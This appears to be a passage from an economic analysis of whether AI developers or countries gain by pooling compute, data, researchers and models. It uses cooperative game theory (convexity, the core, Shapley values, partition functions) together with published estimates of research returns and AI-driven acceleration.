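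The market for open models is more informative, because many companies can serve the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies serving open models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and that more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. If serving kept getting much cheaper with size, small providers would struggle to survive unless investors covered their losses, which may be happening for some. Economies of scale in serving therefore probably run out well below the size of the whole market, so the case for a joint project rests mainly on training and research.

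Members of a coalition can all use the same model, but two members can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, which limits the gains from non-rivalry. If a newcomer brings many users and no chips to a project already short of chips, it may add less to a large coalition than to a small one.

### The reply from the monopoly side

Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition, but they think it may not last. Because spending on compute for leading models is growing so fast, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Early competition among digital platforms ended similarly, with losses driving most of them out. The same could happen in AI unless the market grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier. So far it has, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

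That may change. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, according to figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which puts revenue for the first three quarters at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Some of that compute will serve customers, but a developer that wants to compete will need to make similar commitments. Followers already have far less to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

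Goldstein and Salib also limit their argument to the market for models. The markets for chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023 and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. A joint project that trains its own model may still depend on one of these suppliers, and the supplier could take part of the saving by charging more.

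Korinek and Vipra also describe what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, so its lead may grow instead of shrinking. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a bet on this process and notes Anthropic's warning that it would lose to rivals without it. Such a loop would make fast following less effective, because followers would be chasing an accelerating leader. It would also raise the value of joining a project early. But a coalition of late starters would need enough resources to reach the frontier before the leader moved further away. Until it had them, the joint project would be worth little more than the open models its members could already download.

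## Data: overlap, coverage and voluntary sharing

Sharing a model favours convexity because each newcomer's contribution benefits everyone who already uses the model. Data are also non-rival, but a joint project gains nothing from records it already has, and new records usually improve a model less as the pool grows. Both effects tend to make a newcomer's data less valuable to a large coalition than to a small one.

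### Overlap and the learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the part of the loss that comes from limited data falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of training tokens. If three parties have equal amounts of text with no overlap, adding the second party's text to the first's reduces this part of the loss by 18%, and adding the third's reduces it by another 9% of its original value.

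Overlap makes the contributions shrink faster. Suppose A has data on topics 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3, and a model is worth 1 for each topic it covers. A coalition might earn that value once, by selling the model's services, or every member might use the model and get the full value:

| Members | Topics covered | Worth if the coalition earns the value once | Worth if every member uses the model |
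|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the coalition earns the value once, the first, second and third members add 2, 1 and 0. The core is empty, because each party could make 2 alone but all three together make only 3. If every member uses the model, they add 2, 4 and 3. The game is still not convex, but equal shares of 3 are in the core. They are the only stable division, because the three pairs are worth 18 in total, twice the grand coalition's 9. Any extra cost of admitting the third member would leave the core empty.

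Overlap matters more here than the flattening of the learning curve. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be what a model is worth to each user when it learns from one, two or three equal members' data. If every member uses the model, the game is convex when

q₃ − q₂ ≥ (q₂ − q₁)/3.

The third party's data therefore need to improve the model only a third as much as the second's did. If value is proportional to the reduction in loss, text without overlap passes this test, because the third party's improvement of 9 is half the second's 18. The three topics fail it because the third party's data do not improve the model at all.

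Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derived how fast contributions fall in a large pool. If an owner with nᵢ records joins k others who have n̄ records on average, it adds about

(nᵢ / k n̄) · cᵢ,

where cᵢ measures how its data differ from the pool's in ways that affect the model. An owner thus adds about half as much to a group of 20 as to a group of 10, because its records make up half as large a share of the total. An owner whose records have the same mix as the pool's adds almost nothing, even if it has many. The result assumes that value changes smoothly with the mix of records, which rules out thresholds.

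A stable division can exist even when members' contributions fall as the coalition grows. Let uᵢ(S) be the value to member i of a model trained on coalition S's data, and let v(S) be the sum of uᵢ(S) over the members of S. If more data never make the model worse for anyone, all the parties can use the joint model and pay each other nothing. The members of any coalition S then get a total of uᵢ(N) summed over S, where N is the set of all parties. This total is at least v(S), so the division is in the core. The argument can fail if some members' data harm the model for others, or if the members compete with one another.

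The Shapley value is less dependable. Suppose A and B have the same data set, C has no data, and a model trained on the data set is worth 1 to each of the three. The only division in the core gives each party 1, so C pays nothing. If either owner tried to charge, C could get the data from the other. The Shapley value gives A and B 7/6 each and C 2/3, because it credits both owners for data that C needs from only one of them. This division is outside the core, since A and C together receive 11/6 but could get 2 by leaving B out.

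### Data that are useful only together

Some data sets are worth more combined than the sum of their separate values. Suppose hospital A has the genetic records of a group of patients, B has their treatments and C has their outcomes. If a useful model needs all three, only the grand coalition is worth anything, and the game is convex. But if a fourth hospital, D, has a copy of the genetic records, A and D are substitutes. The game is then no longer convex, and A and D both receive nothing in every core allocation.

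Data on rare diseases or languages with few speakers may be useful only above a threshold. Suppose a diagnostic model needs 1,000 cases to be useful, and each member country gains 1 from a useful model. If three countries have 400 cases each, all three are needed, and the game is convex. If they have 600 each, any two have enough. The first country to join then adds 0, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1, so the game is not convex, although equal shares are still in the core.

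*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) shows how thresholds arise even in simple learning problems. Suppose a program must learn whether numbers between 0 and 1 are above or below one half. After seeing only the example 0.3, it answers "below" every time and is right half the time. With a second example at 0.8, it places a boundary midway between the two, at 0.55, and its accuracy rises to 95%. A third example at 0.7 moves the boundary to 0.5 and adds only the last 5 percentage points.

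The paper also tested two real learning problems, a standard classification task and the recognition of handwritten 3s and 5s. The largest violations of diminishing returns shrank as the pool of examples grew. The players in these experiments are single examples, but the pattern probably also holds for organisations. A joint project that starts with a large general corpus should get diminishing returns from more general text, and increasing returns mainly in areas where no member has enough data alone.

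### When members' data differ

Hospitals or companies may be unwilling to hand over their records. In federated learning, each party trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a coordinator, which averages them. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, asked which groups would stay together voluntarily. In their simplest case, each party wants to estimate an average for its own population, such as the effect of a procedure on a hospital's patients. If M parties with n records each combine their estimates, each can expect a squared error of

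μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M,

where μ is the noise in a single record and σ² measures how much the true averages differ between parties. The noise shrinks as the group grows, but the bias from other parties' populations increases. Which effect is stronger depends only on whether n is below μ/σ². Below that threshold, every party does best in the grand coalition. Above it, every party does best alone.

The parties in this model cannot pay each other, but a formula in Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, makes it possible to add payments. If we weight each party's error by its number of records, a group with N records in total has a combined error of

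μ + σ²(N − Σnᵢ²/N).

For s parties of equal size, the saving compared with working alone is (s − 1)(μ − σ²n). Below the threshold, this is the fixed-cost game again, so it is convex. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 10 records, and the savings for three parties are as follows:

| Records held by A, B and C | A and B save | A and C save | All three save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
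| 5, 5, 25 | 5 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 25, 25, 25 | −15 | −15 | −30 |

In the middle row, A and B save more without C, because C's many records pull the average towards C's population. Even with payments, the best arrangement is for A and B to combine and C to work alone. More generally, Donahue and Kleinberg show that adding parties to one group, smallest first, until the next one would do better alone gives the grouping with the lowest total error. Stable groupings have at most nine times the lowest possible error, but the grand coalition's error has no such limit.

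Personalised models can remove the conflict. In another of their examples, three parties have 30 records each and a fourth has 300, all well above the threshold. If each party can mix the joint model with its own, all four gain from federating, but the three small parties have an error of 0.280 in the full group and 0.278 without the large party. If each can choose a separate weight for every other party's model, their error in the full group falls to 0.269 and nobody wants to leave. A party can always give an unhelpful model a weight of zero, so another member cannot make its own model worse.

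Payments can also help, depending on the rule that sets them. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, tested two rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. When members divided each group's surplus equally, no grouping was stable in three of the five runs, because some party would always gain by moving. The other rule sets a positive or negative amount for each pair of parties and pays it to both when they are in the same group. When a party gains by moving, the sum of these amounts over all pairs that share a group rises by as much as the party gains. That sum cannot rise forever, so the moves eventually stop. In all five runs, this rule reached the best grouping, judged by the groups' estimated values. It ensures only that no party would gain by moving alone, which is a weaker guarantee than the core offers.

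### Sharing data with competitors

Close competitors often have the most useful data for each other, but a firm that improves its model can take customers from the other. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how much data to share while they compete for the same customers. An exchange is stable if no group could increase all its members' market shares by sharing only among themselves, even if the outsiders then shared everything with one another.

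If all customers choose the most accurate model, a stable data exchange always exists, but it may leave some firms out. For example, two of three identical firms can share all their data with each other and take half the market each, while the third gets nothing. If less accurate firms also attract some customers, this arrangement is unstable, because the third firm can offer one of the two all its data in return for a small amount of data. That partner becomes the most accurate firm and gains customers, and the third firm gets some too. Such markets may have no stable exchange, though one exists if the members of each coalition divide their revenue equally.

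The instability is limited when there are many identical firms whose market shares are proportional to the data they receive, because no group that leaves a full exchange can raise every member's share by more than about 21%. Tang and colleagues also simulated 12 firms predicting Californian house prices. Each firm had only some of the relevant kinds of information, and its accuracy depended on the kind it had least of. When customers chose only the most accurate firms, a simple procedure found a stable exchange in all 30 tests. But the analysis assumes a fixed market size, so sharing only moves customers between firms. A joint project whose better AI model attracted new customers would have more to divide.

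### Dividing credit for data

Researchers who value training data usually treat each data set, or even each record, as a player and the accuracy of the resulting model as the coalition's worth. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, objected to the field's reliance on the Shapley value. If the purpose is to pay suppliers, they argue, the payments should be in the core. Because accuracy has diminishing returns, the core is often empty. They therefore use the least core, which finds the smallest shortfall e for which some division of v(N) satisfies

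x(S) + e ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In the three-topic game where the coalition earns the value once, e is 1. Each party receives 1, so every party and every pair gets 1 less than it could make on its own.

Checking every coalition is impractical because each additional player doubles the number of coalitions. Yan and Procaccia prove that checking a random sample is enough to satisfy the condition for nearly all coalitions, but that sampling is not enough for the nucleolus. In their experiments, they ranked training examples by value and retrained models without the highest or lowest ranked. With limited computation, the least core identified useful examples clearly better than the Shapley value on artificial data, and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish.

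Later tests gave mixed results. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and found the method sensitive to the learning problem and difficult to apply. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) found that the least core ranked examples better on some data sets and the Shapley value did on another. A new version of the least core in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) beat the Shapley value in nearly all comparisons. But these tests measure how well a method finds useful examples, which is weak evidence about whether data owners would stay in a project.

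Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) note in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* that a coalition can reward its members with copies of the model instead of money. Their rule requires any two members to gain equally from each other's participation. Suppose one party's data are worth 1 to it, a second party's data are worth 2 to that party, and a joint model is worth 3 to each. The second party gets the full model and gains 1, so the first may also gain only 1 and gets a version worth 2. This is fair in their sense, but it gives the first party a worse model even though a full copy would take no extra resources to provide. Giving both parties the full model and having the first pay the second would avoid this waste.

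The skills of AI agents can overlap, as data can. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (August 2026), the game is submodular because a second agent that checks code adds little to the first, so Shapley's theorem does not apply. In a simulation with eight agents, a procedure that added agents only while each one improved the net result used about two per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 39% when all eight were used.

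The paper leaves open whether such a game can have a non-empty core. If the empty coalition is worth zero, the core is non-empty only when cooperation adds nothing. A core division must give each agent at least its worth alone, so v(N) must be at least the sum of those worths. With falling contributions, v(N) is also at most that sum. The two are equal only if every coalition is worth exactly the sum of its members' separate worths.

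### Reinforcement learning environments and synthetic data

The public web text that developers hold overlaps heavily, because they can all collect the same pages. If reinforcement learning is now the main source of progress, as Goldstein and Salib argue, environments (sets of tasks whose results are checked automatically) may be a more valuable contribution than text. Overlap between developers' environments is hard to measure because many are private, but the way models learn from them gives some indication.

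In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the better attempts. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. With a success rate of p and eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, 57% when p is 10%, and 8% when p is 99%. One party's hard tasks may therefore be almost useless until another party's easier tasks have raised the success rate. Such sets of tasks are complements, which favours convexity. Two sets that teach the same skill at the same level overlap as text does, because training on one leaves less to learn from the other.

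Synthetic data reduce the need to pool. A party with enough compute can generate its own data with a model, so it can do more without the others. Two parties that use the same open model are also likely to generate similar data, so they gain less from pooling it. Pooling is most useful for records that no model can generate reliably, such as the outcomes of medical treatments or measurements from factories and laboratories.

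Overlap has the opposite effect when the parties have yet to build their environments. Suppose A needs environments for areas 1 and 2, B for 2 and 3, and C for 1 and 3, and each area costs 1. Alone, each party pays 2. Any two together pay 3 instead of 4, and all three pay 3 instead of 6. The first party to join adds no savings, the second adds 1 and the third adds 2, so the game is convex, although the pattern of overlap is the same as in the three-topic example. Parties with similar needs therefore have more to gain from dividing the work before they build their environments than from pooling finished ones.

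## Researchers and experiments: duplication, complementarity and feedback

Developers can also divide up research before they start it. A joint project would run each experiment once, and all its members could use the result. Research affects the returns to compute as well, because better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model. With fixed algorithms, a game of pooled compute is convex only if value more than quadruples each time the time horizon doubles. If a larger project also finds better algorithms, the game can be convex even when value rises less steeply than that.

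### From research effort to better algorithms

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given capability. Let R be research effort, an index that combines human researchers, experimental compute (chips for trying out ideas) and AI labour (chips that run AI models as researchers). In the simplest version, with constant elasticities,

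dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ.

If effort rises by 1%, algorithms improve λ% faster. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last.

When inputs grow steadily, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a constant rate. This requires A^(1−φ) to rise in proportion to R^λ, so A is proportional to R^r, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. A permanent 1% increase in research effort R eventually makes algorithms r% more efficient. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives an estimate of r.

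Two more elasticities complete the model. One links algorithmic efficiency to capability, and the other links capability back to research effort, since more capable models are better research assistants. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

| Elasticity | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency in research effort (r) | about 1 | Developers do not publish how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour |
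| Capability in algorithmic efficiency | 6.5, or about 4.5 ECI points per doubling | Assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale |
| Research effort in capability | 9% per ECI point, probably too high | Based on employees' estimates of their own productivity |

The value of r depends on the assumption that efficiency and effort both tripled every year. The assumption about effort is reasonable, because staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The growth in efficiency is less certain, with estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models to 10-fold for the whole development process. If effort tripled, r could be between 0.8 and 2.1.

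### Parallel researchers

Researchers working at the same time try some of the same ideas and can't build on results that nobody has yet. Doubling their number therefore less than doubles the pace of progress, so λ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this penalty in their model but do not estimate it.

The estimate of r does not determine λ. An r of 1 could mean that there is no duplication and no help from past progress (λ = 1, φ = 0), or some of both (λ = φ = 0.5). In either case, a project with twice the effort has algorithms twice as efficient in the long run. But suppose two projects start with equally efficient algorithms, one puts in twice the effort of the other, and the smaller project's efficiency triples in a year. The larger project's algorithms will then be 67% more efficient than the smaller one's if there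 is no duplication, but only 38% more efficient if λ is 0.5.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess, made in April 2026, that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if everyone at an AI company worked four times as fast. This implies that the elasticity of progress with respect to labour alone is about 0.4. Adding researchers would probably help less than speeding up existing ones, because added researchers can duplicate each other's work. A joint project that doubled its staff but not its compute might therefore speed up by less than a third.

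Duplication prevents convexity if the coalition earns the value of its research only once. With λ = 0.5 and worth proportional to the pace of progress, three equal developers joining one at a time would add 1, 0.41 and 0.32. If every member uses the results, coalitions of one, two and three members are worth 1, 2.83 and 5.20, so the developers add 1, 1.83 and 2.37. As with a shared model, faster progress benefits everyone already in the coalition, and this outweighs the duplication among its researchers.

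### Repeated experiments

Rivals also repeat one another's work, because each keeps its results secret. The potential saving depends on how much they spend on experiments, and they appear to spend a lot. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on research compute with what it cost to train the models they released:

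| Developer | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, and without that model the share falls to about 12%. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The remaining 90% includes synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments.

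A coalition pays only once for an experiment that several members need, which tends to make the game convex, as sharing the cost of fine-tuning does. Suppose three developers each spend 90 on experiments and 10 on a final run. Each pair has experiments costing 30 in common, and no experiment is common to all three. Two developers who merge and train one model save 40 out of 200, and all three save 110 out of 300, so the second member adds 40 to the savings and the third adds 70.

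Nobody has measured how much developers' work overlaps, and developers can avoid some repetition without merging. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leading models. Such a company should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. The sums at stake are growing, as Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute of all kinds in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

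### Can compute replace researchers?

A developer with many chips and few researchers seems likely to gain from partnering with one that has many researchers and few chips. The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a developer short of researchers can compensate by running more experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra chips are of little use without more researchers. If σ is 0, research uses compute and labour in fixed proportions.

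The elasticity σ is the percentage change in a firm's ratio of compute to staff for each 1% change in their relative prices. A firm that can easily replace people with chips will shift heavily towards compute when wages rise relative to the price of computation. Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, measuring the compute input in two ways. With total research compute, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. With the number of experiments close in size to the firm's largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it suggests that firms use these experiments and labour in almost fixed proportions.

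The disagreement comes from whether experiments must grow with the models. Computation has become much cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment near the frontier has become more expensive, because frontier models have grown so quickly. The data cannot settle which version is right:

- There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year.
- Research compute is not observed. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments in the second version is constant by assumption. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest that experiments took a much larger share in 2024.
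- The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources.
- Calculating the price of compute differently reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

Adding the size of the firm's training runs to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. This is a reason to take the second version seriously, even though its data are worse. Tadepalli also notes that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour, but leaves it out of the model.

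Even a firm answer would not settle whether the game is convex. Recall the example in which two parties hold all the compute and a third holds all the talent, and suppose that worth is proportional to research effort, with constant returns and equal weights on the two inputs:

| σ | First owner of compute adds | Second owner of compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
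| 2.58 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

When compute and talent complement each other more strongly, first combining them adds more value, but a second supply of either input is less useful. The game is not convex in any of these cases.

### More directions, or more secrets?

The main argument for keeping research teams apart is that they explore more directions. Denain and Wu observe that frontier companies face many plausible directions and must spend heavily to learn which ones work at scale. A single leadership team might commit to one direction too early.

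Suppose three teams try different approaches to the same problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of success. If they compete and keep their results secret, each has a 30% chance of getting a solution. If they join forces but still try all three approaches, each has a 66% chance. If a solution is worth 1 to each member, the first, second and third members add 0.30, 0.72 and 0.95 to the project's expected value, so the game is convex. But if the joint project tries only one approach and the extra resources don't improve its chances, each member's chance is still 30%. The benefit of trying different approaches is therefore a reason to keep several independent teams inside a joint project, though this may be hard in practice.

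The case for merging is weaker if ideas spread between separate teams. If the three developers could quickly copy one another's successes, each would have a 66% chance of success without merging. The value of a joint project thus depends on how much of each developer's knowledge stays private.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and colleagues used 809 models from late 2022 to March 2025 to separate the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, and techniques specific to one developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The compute used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Developer-specific techniques accounted for about 14% to 18% of the differences between models overall. They mattered most for smaller models, where one developer's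 compute could be up to 61 times as effective as that of small developers.

This suggests that a coalition at the frontier would gain more from its members' chips than from their secrets. Two models from the same developer could also differ in efficiency by a factor of 41 (comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th), after accounting for release date. Even a good developer therefore cannot reliably reproduce its own best results, and a partner who learned its methods might not be able to either. If the members' techniques work together, however, their effects multiply, which favours convexity. Two techniques that each double efficiency together quadruple it, unless they are two ways of getting the same improvement.

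The data leave out models trained to reason at length, which now dominate the frontier, and the compute figures for many closed models are estimates. More recent evidence suggests that secrets have become more important. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence about what was speeding up that research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. Anthropic evidently believes it has techniques its rivals lack and could copy.

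### AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback from capability to research can make progress accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the acceleration self-sustaining if progress in capabilities would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff or compute. Let e be the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The strength of the feedback is

m = r × e × 6.5,

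and acceleration is self-sustaining when m is greater than 1. With r = 1, the threshold is e = 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per point. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

The paper compares this threshold with a rough figure of 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The gain also covers only people's work, while research effort includes experiments too.

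Other estimates of the gain are lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a note that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa inferred that researchers had become more than twice as productive. If coding used to take half their time and the Cobb–Douglas formula applies, the gain is √8, or 2.8 times, which is 6.5% per point over the same 16 points. The Redwood Research author's best guess in April was that labour had sped up by only about 1.55 times.

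But the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold, while effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will rise as models improve, and an average over 16 points would hide any recent increase.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on recent progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which excluded unreleased models, was 1.7. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. METR also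 warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

To convert METR's result to the model's terms, suppose that before the acceleration, algorithmic efficiency tripled and training compute quadrupled each year. Their combined growth rate was then ln 3 + ln 4, or about 2.5. Doubling the growth of capability adds another 2.5, and METR attributes about 80% of this acceleration, or 2.0, to AI. AI would then have raised the contribution of algorithmic progress from 1.1 to 3.1, making that progress about 2.8 times as fast. If progress is proportional to effort, this gain is again about 6.5% per point when spread over 16 points. It would reach the 15% threshold only if all of it came from fewer than seven points.

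A doubling of the pace does not by itself show that acceleration has become self-sustaining, because training compute was also growing and the threshold concerns what would happen if that growth stopped. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz was less cautious in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

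### What feedback does to a larger pool

Feedback increases the returns from pooling even below the threshold. Suppose a project doubles everything: researchers, experimental compute, AI labour and training compute. Its effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency, eventually rises by a factor of

2^((1 + r)/(1 − m)).

The 1 in the numerator is the direct effect of more training compute, r is the effect of more research, and dividing by 1 − m adds the successive rounds of feedback. The table uses r = 1 and the elasticity of 0.454 between effective compute and time horizon. The last column gives the minimum required β, the elasticity of value with respect to capability, which was 2.2 when algorithms were fixed.

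| Extra research effort per ECI point | Effective compute when the pool doubles | Smallest β for a convex game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 1.1 |
| 4% | 6.5 times | 0.8 |
| 9% | 28 times | 0.5 |
| 12% | about 540 times | 0.2 |

With even modest feedback, the game can be convex without value rising faster than the time horizon. The case for convexity is therefore much stronger for research than for training compute, provided members hold their inputs in similar proportions.

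These figures apply in the long run, if the coalition keeps its algorithms to itself. The estimate of r comes from years when all developers expanded together and used one another's published ideas, so one coalition's return on its own research is probably lower. If outsiders could copy its algorithms immediately, the coalition would keep only its advantage in training compute, and the smallest β would return to 2.2.

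When feedback is exactly at the threshold, the larger pool's advantage keeps growing instead of settling at a fixed multiple. If inputs are fixed and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the growth rate of A is proportional to the square of the pool's size, because a larger pool has both more research effort and more capable AI researchers. If one party alone would make its algorithms 3 times as efficient in a year, two parties working together would make theirs 81 times as efficient, and three almost 20,000 times. The game is therefore extremely convex if a coalition's value is measured by its capability on a given date.

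The result changes if members care about how soon they reach a particular capability, such as a system that can design new drugs. If one party alone needs 24 months, two together need 6 and three need 2.7. Added up across members, a pair saves 36 months and all three save 64, so the second party adds 36 and the third only 28. The game is therefore not convex, although equal shares are in the core. Crossing the threshold favours convexity mainly when the parties value being further ahead.

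Progress would also hit bottlenecks well before a 20,000-fold improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part holds everything back. For instance, code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Some algorithms may also not help at all until training uses more compute.

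The bottleneck determines which members the coalition needs most. If AI labour replaces most human researchers while experiments still need chips, the owners of compute will add more to the project and the suppliers of talent less. In the proposed partnership of India, France and Japan, India would then have a weaker claim to a share of the gains for supplying researchers than it has today.

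## Rival projects: when a coalition's worth depends on the others

If India and France built an AI system without Japan, the worth of their coalition would depend partly on what Japan did next. Japan might work alone or join a group that competes for the same customers. Using v(S) for a coalition's worth means assuming that outsiders' choices make no difference to it. It also means assuming, as Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın note in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), that two coalitions never contest the same resource. AI projects that compete for sales, chips or military advantage violate both assumptions.

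### Worth that depends on the whole arrangement

Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced a more general description in 1963. A partition divides the parties into coalitions, with each party in exactly one. A partition function V(S; π) gives the worth of coalition S under the partition π. With three parties, A, B and C, A alone has two possible worths, one if B and C work separately and another if they work together. A and B together have only one, because C has nobody left to join.

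The effect of other coalitions on S is called an externality. It is negative if S loses when outsiders merge, as it would if they built a better competing system. It is positive if S gains, for example because it can copy what they develop.

With externalities, superadditivity no longer guarantees that the grand coalition is the best arrangement. Suppose three parties are worth 4 each when they all work separately. If two of them merge, the pair is worth 9 and the third party 1, and all three together are worth 11. Each merger raises the combined worth of the parties that merge, since 9 is more than 4 + 4 and 11 is more than 9 + 1. Yet the three are worth 12 in total if they all stay separate. The first merger gains the pair 1 but lowers the third party's worth by 3, which gives the third party a reason to join on poor terms.

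### What those left behind will do

With externalities, the core requires an assumption about how the parties left behind respond when a coalition leaves. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, reviews the main assumptions:

- They stay together as one coalition. The resulting core is the δ-core.
- They fall apart and each works alone. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed this version, the γ-core, in 1997.
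- They do their worst. Robert Aumann's earlier versions, the α-core and β-core, assume that outsiders minimise the leavers' payoff whatever the cost to themselves.

An example of Chander's shows that whether the core is empty can depend on what a party expects the others to do if it leaves. Three parties make 1 each if they all work separately and 24 together. If two form a pair, they make 12, 13 or 14, depending on which two they are, and the party left out makes 9, so externalities are positive. If each party expects the others to split up when it leaves, it expects to make only 1 alone, and a division of 7.5, 8 and 8.5 is stable. If each expects the others to stay together, it expects to make 9 alone. All three would then need at least 9 to stay, or 27 in total, which is more than the 24 they make together, so the core is empty.

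In another of Chander's examples, externalities are negative. Three parties make 15 together. Any pair makes 9, and the third party then makes 1. If all work separately, A and B make 2 each and C makes 9. Equal shares of 5 are stable as long as a party that leaves expects the other two to stay together. But if C expects A and B to split up, it demands 9. That leaves 6 for A and B, who could make 9 as a pair.

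| A leaver expects those left behind to | Core with positive externalities | Core with negative externalities |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together | Empty | Contains equal shares |
| Fall apart | Contains 7.5, 8 and 8.5 | Empty |
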